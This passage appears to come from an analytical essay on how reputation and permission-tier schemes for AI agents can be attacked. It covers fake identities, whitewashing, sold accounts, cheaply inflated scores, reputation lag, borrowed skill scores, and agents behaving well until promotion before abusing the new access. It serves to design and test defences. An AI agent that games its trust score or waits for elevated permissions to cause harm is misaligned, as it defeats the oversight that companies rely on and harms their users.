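Manipulation was cheap because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and accepts ratings of up to 10^38, positive or negative. If n ratings average m, one more rating of (n + 1)τ − nm moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 prevents this, but an attacker can still raise an average to τ with n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up. For an agent with ten ratings averaging 80, ten perfect ratings would raise the average to 90 at a cost of about three cents on Base, and the median agent needed only one.

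The payments were also small. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents, though that was still 259 times the median cost of manipulating an agent's score. Xiong and colleagues didn't establish whether anyone lost money because of the manipulation.

A careful reader could have found most of these flaws in the specification and the contract code:

- One extreme rating can control a plain average without limits.
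- Reviewers don't have to show that they ever used the agent.
- The ban on rating one's own agent applies to particular accounts, so an owner can get around it with a new one.
- Ratings have no common scale, so a 4 could be out of 5 or out of 100.

The designers warned in the specification that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybils, and left it to outside services to decide which reviewers deserve trust. Those services had not emerged by the time of the study. Only live data showed how common the coordinated reviews were, and that at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

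### Limiting what fake identities can gain

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces reviews with payment records. It uses 66.1 million payments, worth $6.1 million, made over 157 days through x402, a standard that lets software pay for a service within an ordinary web request. To rate an unfamiliar service for a buyer, Anduin finds other customers of the services the buyer already uses and checks how much they have paid the unfamiliar one. The rating is a kind of maximum flow through those payments, starting from the buyer.

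An attacker can have thousands of fake customers pay the attacker's own service and lose only the transaction fees. But to affect the rating, the fakes must also pay services the buyer already uses, and that money goes to somebody else. Ramji and colleagues prove that spending m dollars this way can't produce a rating above m, however many fakes the attacker creates. For example, a thousand fakes that pay one cent each can contribute no more than $10.

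The researchers tested Anduin on 813 buyers who later tried a new service. Its best version ranked the service the buyer chose first 22.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% for ranking by number of customers. Counting how many of the buyer's fellow customers used each service did slightly better, at 23.2%. But an attacker could top all 813 lists for $358 under that method, compared with $8,259 under Anduin, or 20% of what those buyers spent. Topping only the largest buyer's list under Anduin cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending.

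These costs are for an attacker who doesn't own any service the buyer already uses and whose own service has had no payments from honest customers. An attacker who runs a decent service for a while before cheating could do better. The true cost may also be lower if the attacker has a use for the services the fakes pay for. The test measured whether Anduin could predict purchases, which isn't quite the same as finding good services.

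*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much honest agents can lose to an attacker. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to each other, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. The payment ties up that trust until the buyer gives either a good report, which frees it, or a bad one, which destroys it. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to an attacker's accounts, those agents can have at most $20 at risk at any one time, because all the fake accounts share the same $20.

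In simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk under AgentValve stayed constant, while under policies that added up good reports it grew 10,000-fold. The constant amount follows from AgentValve's design, so the experiment mostly confirms that the program works as intended. The limit applies to the amount at risk at any one moment, not to losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the system frees the trust and the attacker can use it again. AgentValve also needs a set of honest accounts to start from.

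This protection also blocks some payments by honest users. In a network built from real Ethereum transactions, 44% of sampled payments were impossible because there wasn't enough trust between the two parties. Even the loosest reported settings let through only half of all requests. Denser synthetic networks let through nearly all requests, so the problem may shrink as a market grows.

A company with trust tiers could borrow the main idea without a blockchain by setting limits per operator instead of per agent. If an operator's 20 agents share one daily refund limit of $500, registering a twenty-first doesn't increase how much the operator can steal.

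### Starting again after misconduct

*Whitewashing* means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies it with a repeated game. In each round, players pair off at random and choose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the history of every name, but changing names is free.

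If names were permanent, players could defect against anyone who cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone would cooperate. But when players can change names freely, a cheat can gain a point and return as a trusted newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating if anyone cheats, but in a large group somebody will make a mistake in almost every round, and cooperation would collapse. A more robust solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes defect against them. Anyone who changes names has to go through this again.

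Honest newcomers pay these dues too, and Friedman and Resnick proved that there is no much better alternative. With many players and rare mistakes, no stable pattern of play gives an average payoff noticeably above

1 − α/(2 − α)

points per round, compared with 1 under permanent names. If 10% of players leave each round, the limit is about 0.95.

The proof rests on two ideas. First, established players must do enough better than newcomers that nobody would profit from cheating and starting again. Second, the least wasteful way to create this gap is for an established player to defect against a newcomer. The newcomer loses 2 points and the established player gains 1, so the group loses only 1. If both defected, the group would lose 2 points and the newcomer would be only 1 point worse off.

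AWS's probation tier imposes dues in the form of restricted permissions. In Friedman and Resnick's model, such dues are less efficient than a transfer from newcomers to established players. But reputation in the model serves only as a reason to behave well. Probation also helps a company find out whether an agent is competent, so it is probably less wasteful than the model implies.

How much an agent gains by taking a new identity depends on the score newcomers start with. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents jointly decide what belongs in a shared knowledge base. Each agent's score is (good outcomes + 1) ÷ (all outcomes + 2), before the system gives older outcomes less weight. An agent with two good outcomes and seven bad ones has a score of 0.27, but could get 0.5 by returning with a new API key. To deter this, the system gives newcomers very little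 voting power, doesn't let them review others' work and subjects them to extra scrutiny. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes an older system, Sporas, which gives newcomers the lowest possible score, so users can't raise their scores by taking a new name.

AWS's rolling window also reduces the incentive to discard an identity, because 50 good actions push every bad one out of the window. Starting over with a new identity saves no time if a new agent also needs 50 actions before it has a valid score, but it could be much quicker if the system scores newcomers from their first action. In both cases, a new identity would escape a permanent ban on the old one.

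Charging for each identity discourages resets, but a suitable price is hard to find. Suppose players stay ten rounds on average, and one point is worth $100 to a rich player but $1 to a poor one. Cheating gains one point, so the fee must be at least $100 to deter the rich player. The poor player expects to earn only about ten points, worth $10, so would never join.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks each person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for each setting. Cryptography lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone could use carbon paper to sign a letter inside a sealed envelope. In their model, these identifiers restore nearly full cooperation without any dues. The solution depends on a trusted authority that can tell people apart, which Douceur gave no method for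 creating.

### Sold, lent and stolen identities

A once-in-a-lifetime identifier can still be transferred to a new owner. ERC-8004 makes this easy because each identity is a transferable token. A transfer clears the agent's payment address, but the agent keeps its number and the ratings attached to that number. Transfers can also be innocent. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, had transferred 6,909 of the 6,975 identities it received at registration, so treating every transfer as suspicious would cause many false alarms.

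There is an economic argument for allowing sales. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which owners have a reason to behave well until they exit because they can sell a good name. In another of his models, less skilled players buy names from more skilled ones, which makes reputations less informative but not worthless. That loss of information may be acceptable for a shop's name, but allowing sales seems a poor choice for an agent that can delete files, because the company needs to know whether the current operator is competent.

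Prost's proposed system forbids transfers of reputation, but this rule is hard to enforce because an owner can hand over a password. A victim of account theft has a reason to report it, whereas someone who rents out an account will keep quiet and can pass any repeat identity check on the customer's behalf.

Access programmes that give vetted users stronger models, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, are an obvious target. Vetting makes fake accounts harder to create, because each one needs another applicant who can pass. It may also make existing accounts more attractive to buyers, who would not have to pass vetting themselves.

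A seller has to weigh the price against the risk of losing access. If a consultant values future access at $5,000 and has a 10% chance of being caught and losing it, the sale costs them $500 on average, ignoring legal penalties. That expected loss is smaller if banned users can easily rejoin through a new employer. Tying approval to a person for life, as with Friedman and Resnick's identifiers, would increase it.

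The consultant could also keep the account and forward strangers' requests, then return the answers. The login, device and location would stay the same. A company might notice an unusual volume or mix of requests, and a usage cap would limit how many customers one reseller could serve. For business accounts, the company also has to decide who is responsible for resale. If a whole firm could lose access because one employee resold it, the firm has a good reason to watch for resale.

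Stricter identity checks also burden honest users. Friedman and Resnick cite whistle-blowers and political dissidents as people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A researcher who investigates government spyware might need a stronger model but be unwilling to submit a passport to get it.

### A new model behind an old record

An identity can keep the same owner while the agent behind it changes. An ERC-8004 owner can change the link to the file that describes the agent and lists its services, so old ratings can end up attached to a different program. In Johnson's protocol, an agent's permanent identity is its API key, which doesn't show what model is using it. Histories can also merge. Ramji and colleagues note that Anduin can't tell agents' records apart when they share a payment address.

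It would help to keep separate records of misconduct and competence. The misconduct record would follow the operator to any agents they run next. The competence record would belong to a particular combination of model, prompt and tools, and would count for less when any of these changes. Someone who bought an agent would then acquire some evidence of the software's competence, but none of their own honesty.

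Sending an agent back to T1 after every change would be too strict. On the slowest reading of the AWS rule, reaching T4 takes 297 actions, or about a month at ten actions a day. If the supplier updates the model monthly, the agent would return to T1 almost as soon as it reached T4. Operators would be tempted to delay updates, including safety fixes. A more workable rule might drop the agent one tier until the new version has successfully repeated a sample of the agent's old tasks.

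### Comparing the price of an identity with the value of a tier

Before release, a team can estimate what each way of getting an identity would cost an attacker and compare that with what the attacker could gain. For a refund agent, a tier is worth roughly what the agent could pay out before someone stops it. If T3 allows $500 a day and the company would take two days to notice a problem, T3 is worth up to $1,000 to an attacker.

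To find the cost of a new identity, testers should try to register a first, second and tenth agent on a copy of the system without revealing that they share an operator. The tenth may cost much less than the first if agents can be registered in batches. On Ethereum, one ERC-8004 transaction registered 182 agents. The team then adds the cost of earning the tier to the cost of registration. At one cent per trivial action, the 297 actions needed for T4 would cost $2.97, which is far too little to protect a tier worth $1,000. A $1,000 deposit could fix this but would exclude many small operators, so it may be better to reduce the payout limit or share it across each operator's agents.

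Testers can give two agents the same bad record, then let one work its way back while the other starts again under a new name. If the renamed agent regains its old tier with less effort, the scheme rewards whitewashing. Testers should repeat this for each penalty, since starting again may help a lot after a ban even if it doesn't help after a low score.

To simulate the purchase of an account, the team should use test accounts, because buying real ones would reward the people who sell them. One employee hands an account to another, who uses it from a different device for different work, and the team records how long it takes anyone to notice. They should also try forwarding requests through the original owner and changing the model behind an agent. From the results, the team can roughly estimate the chance of detection and use it to estimate the lowest price a seller would accept.

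For fake, discarded and sold identities, the comparison should use the most valuable account an attacker could get, because averages can mislead, as the cheap attack on Anduin's largest buyer shows.

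## Scores that can be earned cheaply

Even when a record clearly belongs to one agent, the score computed from it may be poor evidence of how that agent would handle the actions the next tier permits. An agent that correctly lists fifty folders has shown very little about whether it would delete the right files, but under the AWS formula those listings could count in full towards permission to delete.

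### How low each measure can go

A safety measure of 80 is enough to enter T4 if the other four measures are at 100 (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96). This table gives the lowest value that is enough for each measure under the same assumption:

| Measure | To enter T3 (76) | To enter T4 (96) | To keep T4 (91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 84 | 64 |
| Safety | 0 | 80 | 55 |
| Consistency | 0 | 80 | 55 |
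| Compliance | 0 | 80 | 55 |
| Efficiency | 0 | 73.3 | 40 |

AWS doesn't explain how it calculates safety from individual actions. If safety is the percentage of actions without a violation, an agent could break a boundary in 10 of its last 50 actions and still qualify for full access.

The separate safety floor, whose value AWS doesn't give, is supposed to prevent this. A floor of 60 would keep very unsafe agents out of T3 but wouldn't make T4 harder to enter, because the formula already requires a safety score of at least 80 there. Only a floor above 80 would do that, and it may be stricter than a company wants for lower-tier agents, which can do much less. Giving each tier its own floor would avoid this conflict.

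*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) combines ten measures into a trust score out of 100. It publishes its floor, so anyone can check what the floor allows. If security, faithfulness to what the tools returned, or consistency with the expected steps scores 29.9 or less, the total can't exceed 30. Security has a weight of only 8%, so an agent with a security score of 30 and full marks elsewhere gets a total of 94.4. If its security score were 29.9, its total would be 30.

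Averaging can also bring back the problem that a floor was meant to solve. Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks. GPT-5 averaged 80.6 across all nine despite scoring 30 on two of them. One involved instructions planted in an email, and the other was a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules. Each model attempted each task only once, so the individual scores are noisy, but a company that applied a floor to each task and then averaged the results would have the same problem.

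### Which measures an agent or operator can influence

An operator who wants a high score can mostly get one by choosing easy tasks for the agent. Listing a folder takes one tool call, has an obvious right answer and involves nothing close to a forbidden action. If the agent does this fifty times and gives a sensible reason each time, it could get full marks on all five measures. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because any weighted average of five 100s is 100.

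Accuracy can mislead even when the person who writes the expected results is honest, because an agent may pass for the wrong reason. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes checking whether an agent passed through traceable work or a shortcut, and whether repeated runs under the same conditions give similar scores. Both checks seem worthwhile for any task that counts towards promotion.

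Avoiding difficult situations makes it easy to keep a safety score high. Nag and colleagues call agents "safe by incompetence" when they escape an attack only because they don't understand the task. For example, an agent that can't work out how to send a file will never send one to the wrong person. Operators can also keep the score high by rarely rejecting the agent's proposals.

The consistency score rewards repetition, and may penalise an honest agent for starting to use the tools its promotion has just unlocked. The agent can influence its compliance score through the reasons it writes, and an operator can raise the efficiency score by picking tasks that succeed on the first attempt.

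### Easy work and expensive mistakes

*Value imbalance* means that an agent or seller earns trust on easy, low-value work and then exploits it on something valuable. *ReputationPro* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a seller who honestly sells 198 SIM cards at $1 each and cheats two buyers of $700 phones. With 198 good ratings out of 200, the seller has a trust score of 0.99, but only about 12% of the sales by value ($198 of $1,598) were honest. The paper also mentions real cases on eBay, including a Californian who cheated buyers out of more than $300,000.

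The AWS score has the same weakness if it is a plain average over the rolling window. Suppose a T4 refund agent has a perfect score. One refund that fails on every measure lowers its score by 2 points, whether the refund was for $2 or $500. Four such failures leave it at 92, which is still in T4. The agent could therefore keep paying four false claims of $500 for every 46 genuine refunds of $2, losing $2,000 for every $92 it pays out correctly. A safety floor above 92 would stop this, provided the system recognised the false claims as safety failures.

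One remedy is to make rewards and penalties proportional to the size of the transaction, as Gaur and Sharma (2011) proposed in *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market*. But under the version that Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2013) give in *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce*, a seller could still build a good reputation on cheap goods. A first sale worth 100 changes the seller's reputation by 0.236, while a first sale worth 2,500 changes it by 0.416, less than twice as much for a sale 25 times as valuable.

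Strict proportionality is also risky because an operator could stage one huge transaction with a friend that dominates the score, much as a single extreme review could control an ERC-8004 average. Many permissions also have no obvious price, so it is hard to say how many folder listings equal one deletion.

### Harm before the score reacts

*Reputation lag* is the delay between bad behaviour and the fall in reputation that should follow. Suppose a refund agent starts paying one false $50 claim a minute at 5 p.m., and the finance team checks refunds at 9 a.m. the next day. By then the agent has paid 960 false claims, worth $48,000, while keeping a perfect score. AWS scores every tool call, but a refund to a fraudster can go through as smoothly as a genuine one.

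A rolling window adds a second delay even if the system detects every mistake immediately. If a bad refund lowers only accuracy, the agent loses half a point. An agent that starts at 100 still has 91 points after 18 bad refunds in a row, and it loses T4 on the nineteenth. It would never drop out of T3 through lost accuracy alone, because T3 goes down to 71 and an agent with zero accuracy and full marks elsewhere has 75 points.

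The demotion rule can also add delay. In the simulation by Shihab and colleagues, a rule that required three low readings reacted to a sudden decline two steps later than the rule that acted on one large drop.

In *The Reputation Lag Attack*, Sirur and Muller studied how an attacker could best use delays in the spread of news about its behavior. They proved that if old and new actions count equally, no order of actions is better for the attacker than behaving well, waiting for the good news to spread, and then behaving badly for as long as anyone will accept it. Faster communication between users hurts the attacker on average.

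*Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies* (2022) measured how much an attacker gains when news of its cheating spreads slowly, using a simulation of 400 users who tell each other what they know about the attacker. Each user refuses to deal with the attacker once the cheats they know of outnumber the good deals by more than four. If news spread instantly, an attacker who never dealt honestly could cheat only five times in total. When news spread slowly enough, the total approached 2,000, or five cheats per user.

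An attacker who mixed 64 good deals in among the cheats gained only about 64 extra cheats. Making the good deals first and then waiting worked better, because once all 400 users have heard of a good deal, it can let the attacker cheat each of them one more time.

These numbers don't carry over to a company with one central score, because it doesn't rely on gossip, but it still faces a delay in discovering bad outcomes. A practical defence is to limit how much unchecked work an agent can have at once. If an agent can have only 20 unchecked refunds of up to $50 each, the company can lose at most $1,000 before someone checks, however long that takes.

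### Borrowing a reputation from another skill

A natural response to value imbalance is to keep several records. For the SIM-card seller, Zhang and colleagues would show a phone buyer separate scores for that phone, for similar products in a chosen price range and period, and for all sales in that range and period. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes something similar for AI agents, with separate "reputation cards" for different kinds of work.

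Separate records leave less evidence in each one. An agent might have handled hundreds of small refunds but only two large ones. Filling the gap with evidence from related work can go badly wrong, as Xia and Wang (2026) show in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*

They consider a router, a program that sends each task to whichever agent has the highest score for the skill it requires. The router calculates the score like this:

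score for a skill = Σ(w × n × o) ÷ Σ(w × n)

The sums cover every skill the agent has tried. For each one, n is the number of attempts and o is the average result, from 0 to 1. The weight w is 1 for the skill in question, β for a related skill and 0 for an unrelated one.

Suppose an agent averages 0.5 over 4 phone tasks and 0.9 over 20 note-taking tasks. With β = 0.1, its phone score is (4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.9) ÷ (4 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.63. With β = 0, the note-taking tasks would not count, and its phone score would be 0.5. If every weight were 1, the agent would have one overall score of 0.83, which would hide its weakness on phone tasks. A single score like AWS's also hides weaknesses this way.

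Borrowing can be useful. Xia and Wang measure *routing regret*, how much less competent the chosen agent is than the best one available. In a simulation with 12 very different agents and one attempt per skill, borrowing reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107. A β of about 0.1 gave nearly all the benefit.

They then used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark where agents complete tasks in simulated apps. The 14 agents were built from four GPT-4-era models and several programs for organising their work. Each had attempted the same 168 tasks, which the researchers sorted into seven skills by the main app each task used. Sending each task to the best agent for its app gave an average result of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for the best single agent.

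Xia and Wang added a hypothetical attacker with a perfect record in the note-taking app and no experience or ability with the phone app. Honest agents' results in the two apps had a correlation of 0.86, so using results from one to estimate ability in the other looked reasonable. At β = 0.1, the router gave the attacker the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. This figure apparently covers phone tasks alone, because failing at six of the seven apps would average at most 0.86.

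The attacker needs only one perfect note-taking attempt. With no phone attempts, its phone score is

(β × 1 × 1) ÷ (β × 1) = 1.

An honest agent that averages 0.9 over 100 phone tasks, and has no other record, scores 0.9 and loses to the attacker. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.001 doesn't change this. β sets the weight of borrowed evidence relative to direct evidence, and the attacker has no direct evidence, so β appears in both the numerator and denominator of its score and cancels out. The number of note-taking attempts also cancels out, so limiting how many the attacker can make doesn't help either.

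The attack could also mislead the people who run the router. Xia and Wang have a test for whether choosing agents by skill is worthwhile. It showed a gain of 0.19 on the honest data for these two apps, but a loss of 0.06 with the attacker included. A company that trusted the second result might abandon separate skill scores.

Of the four defences Xia and Wang tried, only a zero-evidence gate stopped the attack. The gate prevents an agent from borrowing until it has attempted the target skill at least once, and it brought regret back to 0. Allowing borrowing only between skills whose results correlate failed because these two skills do correlate. Capping the borrowed contribution also failed. A detector identified the attackers perfectly but had no effect unless something acted on its warning.

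Failing a phone task makes the gate fairly hard to get past. After one failure, an attacker needed 64 perfect note-taking attempts to win the phone tasks again, and after two, even 64 weren't enough.

Succeeding once is much easier. Under the formula, an agent with one phone success and no failures has a phone score of 1, whether or not it takes notes, so it may only have to find one easy phone task. Requiring ten successes in a row would be stricter, since an agent that succeeds half the time would have about a 0.1% chance of passing on its first ten attempts.

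The formula is flawed because it treats one success as being as convincing as a thousand. Johnson's scoring rule for the shared knowledge base avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. If the router did the same, the attacker with one note-taking success would score 1.1 ÷ 2.1 = 0.52 at β = 0.1, while the honest agent would score 91 ÷ 102 = 0.89. The attacker would need 73 perfect note-taking attempts to outscore the honest agent, or 728 at β = 0.01. Limiting β would then help, although honest newcomers would also take longer to get work. Xia and Wang didn't test this correction.

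Weber and Taneja promote each skill on its own record, so a good record on one skill can't earn promotion for another. They also use non-overlapping windows for promotion, so one good run can't count several times. But their rule requires a lower correction rate than three windows earlier. Read literally, it would never promote an agent that never needs correcting, so an operator who noticed this would have a reason to make the agent start badly.

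### Testing a planned score

Testers should begin by listing the tasks an agent could do, with the effort each takes and the marks it would probably earn, and then search for the sequence that reaches each promotion threshold with the least effort. If the score is a plain average, that sequence usually repeats the easiest task that earns full marks.

More complicated rules may need an automated search. In *Tuning Evidence-Based Trust Models*, Staab and Engel handled the huge number of possible attacks with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful candidates. They used it to choose settings for a trust model, so a company could search for attacks and better settings together.

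Testing should cover more than the top tier. Ramji and colleagues priced attacks on a ranking of services by usage and found that first place cost $217,539, but a place in the top ten cost only $848. T3 may likewise be far cheaper to reach than T4, and it already lets an agent modify files.

The next test is to remove one measure at a time. Testers can set a measure to zero and see which tier the agent still reaches. In the AWS design, this shows how much depends on the safety floor. They can also delete the measure from the formula, rescale the other weights and recalculate the scores from a trial. If deleting consistency doesn't change any agent's tier, it adds little, at least on those tasks. The trial should include some difficult tasks, because on easy ones all five measures may be near 100 and none will seem to matter.

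Finally, testers should check that the evidence for each promotion matches the risk of the permissions it unlocks. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and permissions in AI agents, rates the risk of an action by the highest of three values, for confidentiality, reversibility and scope. Suppose deleting a file rates 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. An agent with a trust level of 0.6 could delete the file if its risk were the average, 0.4, but would need more trust when the risk is the highest value, 0.9.

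Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the current situation. A trading agent's good results in calm markets may be genuine, but they no longer justify letting it trade alone when the market crashes. Similarly, fifty folder listings can be valid evidence and still not apply to deletion.

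An agent can't build a record of deletions if it isn't allowed to delete anything. Weber and Taneja's tiers offer a way around this, because an agent first produces drafts that a person reviews, and acts alone only later. A file agent could propose deletions for a person to approve, or practise on a copy of the file store. If deletions are too rare to produce a useful record, the company can keep requiring human approval for them and promote the agent only for the kinds of work it has done.

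## Good behaviour until promotion

An agent can do difficult, relevant work for months, earn every mark honestly, and still abuse its new permissions on the day it gets them. A promotion rule uses past behaviour to predict future behaviour, but promotion changes what the agent, or whoever controls it, can gain by misbehaving.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes n actions without a fault, and each action had the same independent chance of going wrong. The 95% upper bound on that chance is

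1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were any higher, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean run.

| Faultless actions | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 297 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A perfect score over AWS's 50-action window is compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. An agent that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 50 actions without a fault. If it then deletes 200 files a day, about four of those deletions will be wrong each day.

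These bounds also assume that the agent behaves the same way after promotion as before. That assumption can fail without anyone intending it, since a promoted agent may get larger jobs and tools it has never used. It can also fail because someone planned it, in which case a longer record of good behaviour is little help.

For example, suppose a company promotes every agent that completes 150 actions without a fault, and 1,000 agents apply. Of these, 890 never fail, 100 are careless and fail 5% of the time, and 10 belong to people who intend to abuse the top tier. A careless agent has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of passing, so the rule will probably exclude all 100. But the 10 agents with bad owners all pass, because their owners make sure of it. Their share rises from 1.0% of applicants to 1.1% of promoted agents. Requiring 1,500 faultless actions would leave that share the same, unless some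 of the owners gave up.

### When it pays to cash in a reputation

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models how people decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. People in the model can show that they are reliable only through their actions, such as giving accurate information or performing useful services. They therefore benefit from building a reputation for reliability, which can sustain long-term arrangements without a binding contract. In some situations, they can also benefit from exploiting that reputation.

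Suppose a dishonest operator in a tier scheme could make $100 by abusing an agent's current permissions. After 100 more good actions, the agent will be promoted and abuse will be worth $10,000. The company bans the agent after any abuse, so the operator gets only one chance. If each good action costs the operator c dollars, waiting for promotion is worth 10,000 − 100c dollars, which is more than the $100 available now as long as c is below $99.

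Few agent actions cost anywhere near $99, and many earn the operator money. If a shop pays the operator $2 for each refund the agent handles, the operator earns $200 from 100 refunds while waiting to steal $10,000.

The risk of discovery reduces the value of waiting, but perhaps less than one might expect. If the company had a 1% chance of uncovering the plan at each action, the agent would have a 37% chance of lasting long enough to be promoted. Waiting would still be profitable if each action cost less than about $56. Even a 1% chance seems high when the agent is doing nothing wrong, because the company would have to learn about the plan from something other than the agent's actions, perhaps an identity check or a tip.

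### Raising the stakes gradually

A company could gradually trust an agent with more, instead of promoting it in one large step. Economists call this "starting small". Joel Watson studied it in several papers, including *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), in which the parties can revise their arrangement as they go. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson explain in *Starting Small* (2016) that rising stakes make the future matter more compared with the present, so even an impatient partner has a reason to keep cooperating.

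In Watson's work, both sides are unsure of each other's intentions. A company deciding whether to promote an agent faces something closer to the one-sided problem in *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, a discussion draft by Kreps (2018). In each period, Alice decides whether to deal with Bob and on what scale. At full scale, she gains 1 if Bob treats her well and loses A if he treats her badly. After one betrayal, she never deals with him again. Alice announces the whole schedule in advance and sticks to it.

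Some Bobs like treating Alice well. The dangerous ones lose 1 in each period they treat her well at full scale, but would gain B from a single betrayal. These amounts shrink in proportion when Alice deals on a smaller scale. Bob values a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain today, where δ is below 1.

Let s be the scale today and s′ the scale in the next period. If Bob betrays Alice today, he gains sB. If he waits one period, he first pays s for behaving well, then gains s′B, which is worth δs′B to him today. Waiting is better when

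s′/s > (B + 1)/(δB)

So Bob waits if the stakes are growing fast enough, and the more he could gain from betrayal, the less growth it takes. With δ = 0.9, he waits only if the stakes grow by more than 48% per period when B = 3, 22% when B = 10, and 12% when B = 100.

If Alice raises the stakes by 30% per period, the Bob with B = 3 betrays her immediately, when she has little to lose. The other two behave perfectly until the growth slows or stops. Raising the stakes gradually therefore exposes attackers who are impatient or have little to gain, but leaves the most motivated ones in place until the stakes are high. Kreps also shows that a Bob who profits from honest dealing never betrays Alice before a Bob who finds it a burden, so the refund operator who earns $2 per action would be among the last to reveal himself.

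In principle, Alice can expose every Bob who finds good behaviour a burden by raising the stakes slowly enough. A Bob with δ = 0.9 waits only if the stakes grow by more than 11% per period, however large B is. At 10% growth, every such Bob would strike at the start, but Alice would need 49 periods to get from 1% of full scale to 100%.

AI agents make this much harder because they act quickly. If an agent can do 50 actions in an afternoon, its operator hardly cares whether the reward comes now or one action later, so δ is close to 1. For B = 100, the stakes would then have to grow by less than 1% per action, and raising them from 1% to 100% would take more than 460 actions. B also depends on the cost of good behaviour. If a betrayal is worth $10,000 and a good action costs one cent, B is a million and the stakes can hardly grow at all. A tier scheme instead keeps the stakes level for a while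 and then raises them sharply at each promotion.

### When Alice lets a bad partner through

Kreps works out Alice's best schedule for a case where half of all Bobs are good, δ = 0.9, and Alice loses 7 from a full-scale betrayal. Of the bad Bobs, 70% have B = 3 and 30% have B = 25.

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 30% | 44% | 65% | 75% | 87% | 100% |

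The Bobs with B = 3 strike in period 0, at 30% of full scale. Those with B = 25 treat Alice well for five periods and strike when the stakes reach 100%. (At these exact growth rates each type is indifferent between several dates, and Kreps assumes it picks the one Alice prefers.)

Alice could expose the second group earlier by going more slowly, but she doesn't want to, because she would have to deal with the good Bobs on a smaller scale for longer, and meanwhile she benefits from the bad ones' good behaviour. This is reasonable when the attacker gains more than the victim loses, as here, where the gain is 25 and the loss is 7. With an agent that can delete a company's files, the attacker may well gain less than the victim loses, since wiping an archive could cost the company a fortune and earn the attacker very little. If there is only one type of bad Bob and A is greater than B, Alice's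 best schedule makes him reveal himself at the start, and if A is larger, her best schedule is at least as slow.

The schedule also has to hold up when Alice reconsiders it partway through. Suppose there is only one type of bad Bob, and he should strike in period 0. If no attack comes in that period, Alice concludes that Bob is good and wants to jump to full scale. But if a bad Bob expects her to do that, he has a reason to wait. A company has the same problem if it fast-tracks agents with spotless records. Each exception looks harmless because the agent has passed every check, but it gives a patient attacker the jump in stakes that makes waiting worthwhile.

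### An experiment on starting small

Andreoni and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma to test how people handle rising stakes. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In each of two stages, a player could either take some tokens or give their partner three times as many. The two stages were worth 10 tokens in total. If the first was worth 4, for example, a player could take 4 or give 12, and then take 6 or give 18 in the second.

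In an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson, a computer randomly chose how to split the stakes between the stages of a game. Pairs earned the most when about a third of the stakes came in the first stage. In the new experiment, 44 people played 20 games each, with a new partner every time, and proposed the splits themselves. The computer picked one of the pair's two proposals. The best split was nearly the same, with about 34% of the stakes in the first stage.

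Players seemed to learn this, as the share who put more of the stakes in the second stage on average rose from 36% in the first six games to 54% in the last six. In the last ten games, pairs earned 10% more when players chose the split than when the computer did. Part of that gain remained after the researchers accounted for the split. They suggest that proposing a sensible split may signal an intention to cooperate.

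Putting even more into the second stage would leave almost nothing at stake in the first. A player could then gain the other's trust by cooperating while giving up very little, and the other player would learn very little from that cooperation. Probation can have the same problem. In AWS's probation tier, an agent can only read and list files, so an attacker who wants to delete them gives up almost nothing by behaving well. Giving agents access to something worth stealing would make probation more informative, but would also lead to some thefts.

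The one-third figure probably doesn't apply to a tier scheme, because it comes from short games between strangers in which either player could cheat and nobody was preparing a single large theft.

### Making patience less profitable

In the operator's example, waiting paid as long as a good action cost less than $99. A company can change the terms of that choice by capping what the top tier allows, making the record more expensive to build, or planting temptations. This table shows the effect of each:

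| Change to the scheme | Waiting pays if a good action costs less than |
|---|---|
| None | $99 |
| Top-tier abuse is worth at most $1,000 | $9 |
| Promotion takes 1,000 actions instead of 100 | $9.90 |
| Half of the opportunities for abuse after promotion are fake | $49 |
| All three | $0.40 |

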